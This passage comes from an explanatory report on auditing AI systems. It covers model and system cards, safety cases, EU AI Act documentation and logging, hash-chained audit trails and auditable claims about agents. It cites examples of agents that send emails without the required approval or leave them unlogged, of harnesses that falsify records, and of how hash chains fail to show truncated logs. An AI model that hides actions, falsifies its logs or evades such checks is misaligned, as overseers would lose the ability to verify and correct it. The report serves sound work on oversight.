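Amironesei and Dunietz kept the requirements light so that the templates would suit every kind of organisation. Anyone may write a stricter "profile" for a particular domain, such as medicine. A profile can make an optional field compulsory but cannot relax a requirement. The draft includes a more detailed default profile. An auditor who is told that a model card follows the NIST template should ask which profile the developer used.

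The draft is voluntary and covers only documents that developers publish. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 for another revision, which may be the last. It plans to submit the result as a proposal for an international standard, and standards committees may then change the text again.

NIST also left out whole systems because it judged the practice of documenting them less mature. Its model template covers the architecture and parameters but not, for example, a separate filter that screens the model's answers. In comments on an earlier outline, the Center for Democracy and Technology had asked for clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. I think the Center was right to ask, since a shortlisting threshold outside the model can determine whether Larkfield keeps its promise.

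### System cards and safety cases before release

Some developers describe the whole product in a system card. Meta used the name in 2022 for an explanation of how Instagram ranks posts, and OpenAI used it that year for its image generator DALL·E 2 and in 2023 for GPT-4. Frontier developers now commonly publish a system card, or a long model card with similar contents, when they release a major model. Developers have not agreed on a list of fields, but a typical card describes the model and its safeguards, reports red-team results and tests for dangerous capabilities, and explains the decision to release.

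A developer chooses what goes into a published card, so an auditor should compare the card with the unredacted red-team reports and look for serious findings that the developer left out. The auditor can also try to get around the developer's fixes. For example, if the developer stopped one prompt from producing malicious software, the same request may still work in different words or another language.

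Checking capability evaluations is slow. In their sample audit plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days to audit a developer's evaluation of cyberattack capabilities.

A safety case sets out an explicit argument about what the results show, while a card leaves that judgment to readers. It starts with a main claim, such as that a model is safe enough for public release, and breaks it into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. The method became established in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. The UK began to require safety cases from the operators of offshore installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988.

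In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted safety cases to advanced AI and distinguished four arguments: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model would behave well even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the simplest to test, but Gomez and colleagues observe that it becomes less useful as models cross capability thresholds. A developer must then rely more on safeguards, and the auditor needs records of how well they work.

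An auditor testing a safety case should start with an assumption that many of the other claims depend on. METR's checklist for Anthropic worked this way. Developers usually want the conclusion their safety case is written to justify, so the auditor should also ask for the evidence against that conclusion.

### Deployment and retirement

Once people are using a system, its developer should keep event logs, monitoring results and incident reports so that an auditor can follow an incident to a change in the model, a safeguard or a policy. Gomez and colleagues give a sample audit finding in which a company could not properly analyse the cause of an incident because it had deleted key data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated.

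Record-keeping should continue after deployment because people can dispute a decision after the system that made it has been withdrawn. The developer should record who withdrew the system and why, where the last version of the model and its settings are stored, and how long it will keep the records behind past decisions. An auditor can test these records by choosing an old decision and asking the developer to find the version of the model that made it.

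Privacy law may require developers to delete some data. Larkfield could delete rejected applicants' CVs and still keep its datasheet, hashes and test results. An auditor could then read about the old tests but not rerun them on the same data.

### What EU law requires for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act makes much of this documentation compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and migration. They also include AI safety components in some regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

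The duties have not started yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, instead of 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Larkfield could therefore keep selling its current tool to private employers without the EU file, as long as it did not significantly change the design.

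Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, including:

- the system's purpose, version and relation to earlier versions
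- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- datasheets covering the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data
- accuracy for the groups on whom people will use the system
- the risk management system and the arrangements for human oversight
- changes over the system's life, and a plan for monitoring it after release

The people responsible must date and sign all test reports. Signatures let an auditor identify whom to interview, but they do not make the results correct.

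The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. It must also keep its quality management documents, its declaration that the system complies, and any decisions by outside assessors. This duty could end while the system is still in use.

### Who checks the EU file

The Act calls its outside assessors notified bodies. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can currently require one. *Article 43*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows assessment either by the provider, through internal control, or by a notified body. According to VDE, a German technology association, biometric providers can use internal control if they have applied the relevant standards or common specifications. Providers of the other Annex III systems use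 internal control.

Larkfield would therefore assess its own recruitment tool. It would have to prepare a detailed file for the authorities, but no outsider would have to read it before the tool went on sale.

Where a notified body is involved, the European Commission's *Annex VII* allows it full access to the training, validation and testing data if it needs them. It can ask for more evidence and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

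The notified body also visits the provider's premises and audits its quality management periodically. The provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

### Documents for general-purpose models

Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, began to apply in August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation suited to the model's size and risk, starting with the tasks the model is meant to perform (*Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

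The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives signatories a standard form for documenting their models. The Model Documentation Form covers the model's identity and architecture, licence and distribution, intended uses, training process and data, and use of computing power and energy. It shows which items are for the EU's AI Office, which are for national authorities, and which are for companies that build on the model. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release.

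Signatories also send the AI Office a model report for each model that may pose systemic risk, though the public may see only a summary. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and includes any available reports from independent evaluators. It also explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and must state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which makes it much like a safety case.

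### Fine-tuning another company's model

Suppose Larkfield builds version 2.0 by fine-tuning another company's language model, which means training it further on Larkfield's own CVs. Larkfield has none of the records from the original training.

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked on a similar case with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They turned the Act's requirements into guiding questions for a recruitment system that uses another company's model without further training. They explain that the company that builds the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance but needs information from the model's developer to demonstrate it. Larkfield would also need information from its model's developer, and would have to keep records of its own training as well.

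| Subject | What Larkfield can document | What the model's developer can document |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | What the developer disclosed, and when | Data sources, filtering, training settings, code changes |
| Original model | Name and version, plus a hash if Larkfield can download the weights | Every saved version |
| Fine-tuning | A datasheet for its CVs, its settings and its reasons for them | The resulting weights and some settings, if Larkfield trained through the developer's online service |
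| Testing | Selection rates and errors on job applications | General tests of capability and safety |
| Use | Complaints, incidents, changes to the tool | Changes to the model or the service |

The auditor can still learn something about a problem's source. Staeves and colleagues list the original model among the traces worth finding, because comparing it with the fine-tuned version can reveal what the extra training changed. An auditor could give both versions the same pairs of CVs that differ only in first name. If both versions favour men's names, the bias probably came from the original model. If only the fine-tuned version does, Larkfield's own CVs or training settings are the likelier cause.

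Other gaps are harder to fill. Larkfield cannot show that its test questions were absent from the original training data, and if they were present, the model's scores may be too high. Testing on CVs written after the original model's release would avoid most of this problem. But no test on CVs will show whether the developer collected its data lawfully or filtered it as it claimed.

The law requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on those models, such as Larkfield, about the type and origin of the training data and how it was curated. The fuller documentation for the authorities also covers methods for detecting bias in the data. As a recruitment company, Larkfield would be more interested in those methods than most companies, but it has no automatic right to see that part.

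For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the Act requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. In July 2026, the European Union added breaches of this duty to the Act's list of finable offences, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

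A small company may still have trouble getting a large developer to negotiate, but it should at least ask for the model's documentation, notice of any changes, and continued access to the version it tested. If the weights are downloadable, Larkfield can store a copy and let an auditor rerun tests years later. The developer may withdraw a model that is available only through an online service, which would leave Larkfield with only its saved test results.

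Larkfield also needs to document what happens when it replaces the original model. VDE notes that a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. Moving to a different language model would probably count as substantial, even if Larkfield fine-tuned it on the same CVs.

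## Logs and claims that can be checked

If a rejected applicant asks what Larkfield's tool did with their CV on 9 March, the answer has to come from a log, a dated list of events that software writes as it runs. Larkfield's datasheet, hashes and saved test results describe only the tool it built and how that tool performed in tests.

Logs are even more important for AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or changing files. An agent's settings show which actions it could take, so an auditor needs a record of the run to see which ones it took. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, changes the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or looked for a way around them.

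### The EU logging duty

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. This requirement starts on the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the documentation duties. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system.

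The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. These logs must record when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that led to each match, and the people who verified the result.

Other providers have to work out which events are relevant. Larkfield might log every CV's score and the shortlisting decision, but not the threshold in force that day. An auditor would then struggle to tell a new threshold from a change in the model. The article also does not say who should write the log or how an auditor could detect missing entries. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures in such work come from confusion about roles or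 from poor oversight.

Two standards, both still drafts in September 2026, should eventually fill in some of the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), companies that follow European standards of this kind are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

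VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft calls for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries about an error should cover its severity, any retries and how the system recovered. A log like this might well have shown the agent's blocked first attempt. But the draft does not specify a format, so auditors may still find it hard to compare logs from different companies.

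### Tamper-evident audit trails

An ordinary log file is easy to edit. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that reveals later edits to it and covers people's decisions as well as technical events. Small programs attached to a company's existing tools add an entry when, for example, fine-tuning starts or a new version goes live. Employees use the same trail to record approvals, exceptions to the usual safeguards, and formal statements about matters such as licensing. Each of these entries names the person responsible and gives their reasons and any conditions.

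One of their examples is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could use the trail to find out which version and settings were live, who had approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. They would still have to work out why the chatbot gave bad advice, because a trail records the order of events but not their causes.

To make the trail tamper-evident, Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain:

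1. The software writes a new entry and adds the hash of the previous entry.
2. It calculates a hash of the new entry, including the hash it has just added.
3. It puts this hash into the next entry, and so on.

If someone edits an entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. An auditor can find the mismatch by recalculating each hash, starting from the first entry.

Checking the hash chain alone can't confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it does. If somebody deletes the last ten entries, the rest still pass the check, and anyone who controls the file can change an entry and recalculate every later hash. To rule out both, someone else needs to hold a checkpoint, a dated copy of a recent hash. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping as an option, but their demonstration software relies on the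 chain alone.

### What makes a claim auditable

Even a well-protected log may not contain what an auditor needs to check a particular claim. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records required, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
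- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" doesn't name a standard, a period or any records to check. Larkfield's promise to meet the four-fifths rule is better because it names a standard, but it still lacks a period and records. An auditable version might state that the tool met the rule in every month of 2026, judged from the tool's log and the list of applications on the customer's recruitment website.

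Zhao and colleagues adapted the definition from accountants. Before accepting an assurance engagement, accountants ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence can be obtained. A claim that every action met a policy can receive one of three verdicts.

The claim is **contradicted** if the records show that even one action within its scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing item, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.

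The claim is **supported** if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every action complied.

Otherwise the claim is **undecidable**, and the auditor names the missing record.

These rules are stricter than those accountants follow, because Zhao and colleagues leave out sampling and materiality. A single bad email among 10,000 contradicts a claim about every email. A company that wants to allow occasional mistakes would have to say so in the claim, for example by promising that 99% of emails comply, and give a matching decision rule.

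Zhao and colleagues also work out what evidence six common claims would need:

| Claim | What would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Version identifiers in the run records that match the documented model, tools and controls | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | A comparison, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach | Actions that bypassed every recorded path |
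| A person approves every external transmission | Permissions recorded by a separate server, each covering the action and its details | What the person understood |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, checked against the records for the two previous claims | Rules that depend on meaning |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and a checkpoint held by someone else, plus a record the agent does not write | Events that no second record covers |
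| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | A named version, results for each data source against a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

The trivial baseline is included because an evaluation score can look better than it is. On Zhao and colleagues' benchmark for spotting excessive permissions, a set of rules based on published security guidance scored 0.654 out of 1 overall, while a rule that flagged everything scored 0.601.

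### The email agent

In the paper's worked example, a firm's agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues constructed the records for teaching and did not run an agent, so the example explains the method but is not evidence of how often such problems occur.

The auditable version of the claim is that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each of these emails needs a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email.

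This claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and one approval can cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries. Zhao and colleagues then vary what the auditor has across five states, A to E.

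In State A, the auditor has only the settings, which allow the agent to email any address and include an approval step. The auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true, because the settings do not record what the agent sent. They do show that the agent has wider permissions than it needs, since its task involves only one outside lawyer.

In State B, three records match. The agent's log lists a grant for an email labelled tx-19. The server's log shows that a user called Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later and calculated a matching hash. This email complied with P-7, but the auditor would have to match every other March delivery in the same way to support the claim.

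**State C: a confirmation without a grant.** On 6 March the agent emailed a document to a press address. Its log for this email, tx-23, contains Alvarez's confirmation from the chat window but no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. This email therefore contradicts the March claim, even if every other email complied.

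Alvarez may well have meant to send the document. The records show only that the chat window logged a confirmation under that account, but P-7 requires a grant. Zhao and colleagues also cite a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

In **State D**, a log has been lost. The agent's log for another email, tx-31, records no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to entries in the other logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. As with tx-23, nobody can find a grant, but here the lost log might have contained one. The verdict is undecidable, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

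In **State E**, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The server has no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent it without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict for this email is undecidable until another record, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it.

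### Why a signed log can be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if no event is missing. Signatures and hash chains help with integrity, but they protect only what the software wrote down. If an agent sends four emails and logs only three, they can't reveal the omission.

The same problem could affect Larkfield. In its March log, the tool shortlisted 180 of 1,200 women, or 15%. Suppose the customer's website recorded 1,350 applications from women that month. If the tool rejected the other 150 without logging them, the true rate was 13.3%. The auditor would miss the missing entries if they checked only the log's signatures.

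*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a hash chain protects against false records written by a harness, the program that runs an agent and usually also records what the agent did. The researchers added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider and made the harness falsify its record in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain verified every time, but a separate ledger that the researchers kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsehoods.

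Logs can also have gaps when the software wasn't designed to hide anything. Another harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, it dropped replies in 19 of 28 runs with one of the models. Dai and colleagues used the harness exactly as its developers had released it, and its records looked complete despite the missing replies.

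Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered some records in one place and assigned three human annotators to each record. A majority of the three noticed the change in only 37% of the altered records, and wrongly judged 10% of the unaltered ones to be altered. The AI reader that detected the most alterations caught 85% of them, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records.

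Comparison with the outside ledger worked much better. In 84 runs for which Dai and colleagues had fixed their rules in advance, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. But the runs lasted at most seven minutes and all took place in the researchers' own setup. A company's agents may run for days and use systems that no ledger covers.

An outside record can also repeat a falsehood. In another experiment, the harness sent the model a false report that a failed software test had passed, and the ledger copied that message. The ledger also recorded whether each program had finished successfully, which exposed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred. An auditor should therefore prefer a record of an action's effects to a second copy of what the agent reported.

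### Three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent

Zhao and colleagues set out three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent:

1. There must be evidence that rules out unrecorded violations, such as a record the agent does not write.
2. If the policy requires a person's approval, an independent record must show that the approval covered the details of the action, such as the recipient.
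3. The auditor must check completeness separately from integrity.

Auditors already apply similar tests to company accounts, for example by tracing a supplier's confirmation back to the books. Agents make the conditions harder to meet because they often record their own approvals, and by default there may be no other record of their actions. The Internet Engineering Task Force draft does not fully solve this because its minimum log fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. An auditor with only those fields could not check P-7.

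Zhao and colleagues prove that a claim cannot be supported unless these conditions are met. They assume that the agent and the team running it write their own records, and may leave out an action but never invent one. They also assume that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, that the agent's team cannot alter those records, and that an approval recorded under a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

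The proofs compare possible histories that leave the same records. Suppose an agent's log lists emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent *c* without a grant and not logged it. The log is the same either way, so a rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable".

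Similarly, if only the agent recorded a person's approval, the independent records would be the same whether or not the person had approved anything. Signatures do not help either, because leaving out *c* does not affect the signatures on *a* and *b*.

Assuming that an agent never invents an entry is unrealistic, given the 14 false sentences in the aider test. Dropping this assumption would not make a claim easier to support, because it only adds to the histories that could have produced the same log. But it could make some contradictions less certain. For example, the agent's own entry for tx-23 shows that the agent sent the email, not a person using its account, but without the assumption, that entry could be invented.

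Independence is a bigger concern for an external auditor. The gateway and the authorization server belong to the firm, though other teams run them. They are probably independent enough for checking the agent's team, but not for an auditor who suspects the whole firm. Outside suppliers may hold better evidence. For example, Dai and colleagues obtained a model provider's own copies of 708 calls to its model, and all 708 matched the ledger exactly.

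Meeting the three conditions does not guarantee that a claim can be supported, because the agent might be able to bypass the gateway. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method either, but they suggest doing so by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Costs, privacy and vague rules

Recording every action seems to add only a negligible delay to an agent's work. Nian and colleagues report measurements from Aegis, a tool that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed record. Across 1,000 actions, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Members of the same group built Aegis, and nobody outside the group has replicated the result.

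Waiting for people to approve actions takes much longer, and someone who has to approve every email may start clicking without reading. Zhao and colleagues would instead let people approve a defined batch of actions through the authorization server, as P-7 does. An auditor can still check this approval.

The extra storage is more noticeable. Dai and colleagues' ledger had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. In practice it was 2.78 times as large, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each copy. Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system could generate millions of entries, which auditors would need software to search and summarise.

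Nian and colleagues acknowledge that keeping full records can conflict with rules that limit the collection of personal data, but they do not offer a tested solution. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, and keeping the full content in a separate store that fewer people can open. They also want companies to log who reads the logs, and they warn against using the logs to surveil workers.

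A hash lets an auditor confirm which attachment the agent sent, if somebody still has the file. It is less useful for Larkfield, whose auditor cannot tell from the hash of a CV whether the applicant was a woman. Larkfield would have to keep that information, perhaps as monthly totals for each group, but the auditor could not trace totals back to individual decisions.

Companies also delete logs. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the AI Act requires companies to keep them for at least six months, and the draft international standard reserves long-term storage for logs that companies need for legal or regulatory purposes. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. An auditor examining a disputed decision two years later might therefore have full documentation of the system but no logs from the time of the decision.

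Some rules are too vague to check from any log. Nian and colleagues limit their method to rules that a computer can test, such as one requiring approval before the agent uses a certain tool. They say the method cannot handle a rule such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer". Even if a log contained the full text of every email, somebody would still have to judge whether a job title and a town were enough to identify a person.

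A company can replace a vague rule with one that is easier to check, such as a ban on customer numbers in emails, but the new rule will miss some of what the old one was meant to prevent. P-7 has this weakness too. If Alvarez had approved a grant for the press address, tx-23 would have complied with P-7, even if the document should never have left the firm.

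## What auditors must write down

If an auditor reports that email tx-23 broke policy P-7, the firm may dispute the finding a year later, when the logs are gone and the auditor has changed jobs. Whoever defends the finding will have to rely on the auditor's working papers. Financial auditors have detailed rules for keeping these papers, but AI auditors have few.

### Working papers in financial auditing

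In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 1215*, a documentation standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It requires working papers that let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the auditors did, when and how extensively they did it, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates of both. The international standard, ISA 230, has much the same test, which in the Hong Kong version, HKICPA's *HKSA 230 Audit Documentation*, also covers the significant judgements behind the conclusions.

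Auditors have to identify the items they inspected. For example, they might write that they started with invoice 452 and took every 40th invoice from October to December, so that someone else could select the same invoices. If they wrote only "checked a selection of logs", nobody could repeat the check.

The auditors must also keep any information about significant issues that contradicts their conclusions, and record how they dealt with it. A team member who disagrees with a final conclusion should document the disagreement. All significant findings go into an "engagement completion document", so a reviewer can find them without searching the whole file.

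The auditors must finish their procedures and reviews before they release the report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45, according to the Federal Register (2024). The new limit applied first to the largest firms and a year later to the rest. In *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, Bramwell explains that electronic papers take less time to assemble and that a shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter them improperly. British auditors have 60 days, according to ICAEW's *Audit file assembly* (2024), but the institute's inspectors still found weaknesses in how firms handled file assembly.

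After the deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file. Auditors may add to it if they give the date, their name and the reason. They must keep the file for seven years after releasing the report. If the file turns out to have a gap, they need persuasive evidence that they did the undocumented work, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. An amended version of the PCAOB's *AS 1215* takes effect on 15 December 2026 but keeps all these rules.

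### Counterparts in AI auditing

The closest legal counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which covers audits of large online platforms. It mainly governs what goes into the audit report, not the auditor's private file.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors meet with a developer's researchers and question them about work that AI has largely done for them, to check that somebody still understands it. The auditors would keep their preparation notes, the agenda, the report, and a recording, transcript or minutes of the meeting, which a review board could consult if the researchers appealed. Auditors who looked at a piece of work and decided not to hold a meeting would write a "screening report" giving their evidence and reason. This would meet the need, mentioned in connection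 with SMACTR, for a record of why an audit stopped early.

| Rule for financial auditors | Nearest counterpart in AI auditing |
|---|---|
| An experienced outsider can follow the work | EU platform audits: the report describes the methods, justifies the samples and has the test results attached |
| The file identifies who did the work | EU platform audits: the report lists each team member and their tasks |
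| Auditors keep evidence against their conclusions | No explicit rule for EU platform audits |
| Nobody may delete papers from the final file | Bodkin and colleagues: tamper-proof storage, as a proposal only |
| Auditors keep the file for seven years | Bodkin and colleagues: a minimum period, with no number |

The lack of a rule on contrary evidence is probably the most serious gap. If a model fails one of ten safety tests and the auditor decides the failure was a fluke, the auditor could leave it out of the file. A reviewer would then see nine passes and have no reason to ask questions.

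### From submitted documents to a published finding

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, adapt financial auditing to AI in a procedure they call a criterion audit. They all work for BABL AI, a company that has sold such audits since 2022, so they have practical experience and a commercial interest. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works and what testing it has had.
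2. **Submission of documents.** The auditee submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor reviews it, asks for more documents or interviews if necessary, and forms a provisional opinion.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by examining official communication logs or watching an employee repeat a calculation, and then reaches a final opinion.
4. **Publication.** The auditor publishes a report that states whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The auditee may check the draft for factual errors first.
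5. **Certification.** The system receives a certificate that shows whether it passed or failed.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 audit criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools. Eight cover the analysis of selection rates, three cover who in the company is accountable for bias, and three cover the company's risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the analysis of selection rates. They added the other six because they doubt that an auditor can trust the figures without knowing how the company produced them.

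Suppose Larkfield submits the test report with the ratio of 0.86. One criterion requires the company to define the tool it analysed, and another requires it to define a positive outcome. The auditor accepts shortlisting as the positive outcome. During verification, the auditor watches an engineer rerun the calculation and sees that the data came from version 1.3, while customers use version 1.4. The published report could then show that Larkfield defined the outcome properly but analysed the wrong version, which would be much more informative to a customer than the word "fail".

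The criteria also affect one another. In an example from the paper, a hiring tool displays candidates over several pages, and recruiters mostly contact those on the first. The auditor who finds this in the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the selection rates, because a ratio calculated without regard to page order could hide the bias.

In this version of the procedure, the auditee runs the tests and the auditor checks them. Lam and colleagues argue that this is efficient and that auditors who do their own testing may lack the distance to judge it impartially. They accept that direct testing better guards against rubber-stamping. Their point about distance is reasonable, but it matters less than who selects the evidence, because an engineer can repeat a calculation perfectly on data that leave out 150 rejected women. A sensible compromise would be for the auditor to check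 most of the auditee's tests and rerun a few on data the auditor chooses.

### One finding in full

Gomez and colleagues set out their sample finding about deleted incident data in six fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk rating | Medium |
| Finding | Incident logs keep too little of the conversation for a proper investigation, and the company deleted key data on its normal schedule before anyone investigated |
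| Impact | Affects the analysis of causes and the improvement of controls, and makes a repeat more likely |
| Recommendation | Includes a set period for flagged sessions, for example 90 days |
| Management response | Involves a playbook, subject to legal review, and is due in the first quarter |
| Owner | A security team |

The last two fields are useful because they commit someone to a repair by a set date. Gomez and colleagues also expect the auditors to follow up and obtain evidence before closing the finding.

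But the format has no field for the criterion or the evidence, although a finding is by definition a comparison of the two. A board member could not tell whether the company broke its own policy or merely fell short of good practice, or whether the auditor looked at two incidents or fifty. Two more lines would fix this. The first could be the company's rule that staff must establish the cause of every serious incident. The second could be that the auditor examined 12 incidents and found data missing for five, with a reference to the working papers.

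### The EU's rules for platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) puts the threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover much more than AI, but many of the duties audited concern algorithms that recommend posts, target advertisements or remove illegal content.

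The platform and the auditor first sign an agreement that lists every duty in scope, the timetable, the contacts for data requests and a way to settle disputes. The auditor attaches this agreement to the report. The report template also has sections for the auditors' qualifications and interests, any third parties they consulted, and any limitations.

For each duty, the auditor must analyse the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. That risk depends on how likely the platform is to break the rule, how likely its own controls are to miss an error, and how likely the auditor is to miss it. The report must also contain the audit criteria, the size of error that would change the conclusion, the planned tests, and any later changes to the plan, so a reader can see if the auditor dropped a test during the audit.

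Auditors must also justify their sample sizes, and Bodkin and colleagues show how they might do so. If a quarter of all items have a fault, a random sample of 17 has a 99% chance of including at least one faulty item. If only 5% have a fault, the auditor needs 90 items for the same chance. An auditor who found no faults in 17 items could therefore rule out widespread faults but not occasional ones.

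The platform may not influence the auditor's methods, but it supplies the benchmarks on which the auditor bases the criteria. For example, a platform might decide that it complies with a duty to handle complaints promptly if it answers 90% of them within two weeks. If the auditor finds that the platform met this benchmark but thinks two weeks is too slow, the auditor can say so in a comment. As with the Illinois Act, the company being audited has considerable influence over what counts as compliance.

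Auditors must work to reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as "high but not absolute". They reach one of three conclusions on each duty:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that would not change the conclusion.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

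One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance on a duty, the report must explain why.

If a conclusion is not fully positive, any recommendations must be specific to the duty and include a recommended timeframe. The platform responds in an "audit implementation report", which has its own template. Platforms have three months after the audit to publish the audit report, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

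### What the published platform audits show

In the first round, published in late 2024, 18 of 19 platforms received negative opinions, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Wikipedia was the exception. The second round, published in late 2025, covered 23 platforms and search engines. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 19 negative opinions, a positive one for Stripchat and a positive one with comments for Snapchat. Temu and XNXX did not publish their reports with the others. Content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*.

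These results are evidence that auditors are willing to criticise the companies that pay them. But readers who want to compare platforms need the conclusions on individual duties, because a platform that broke one rule gets the same overall opinion as one that broke twenty.

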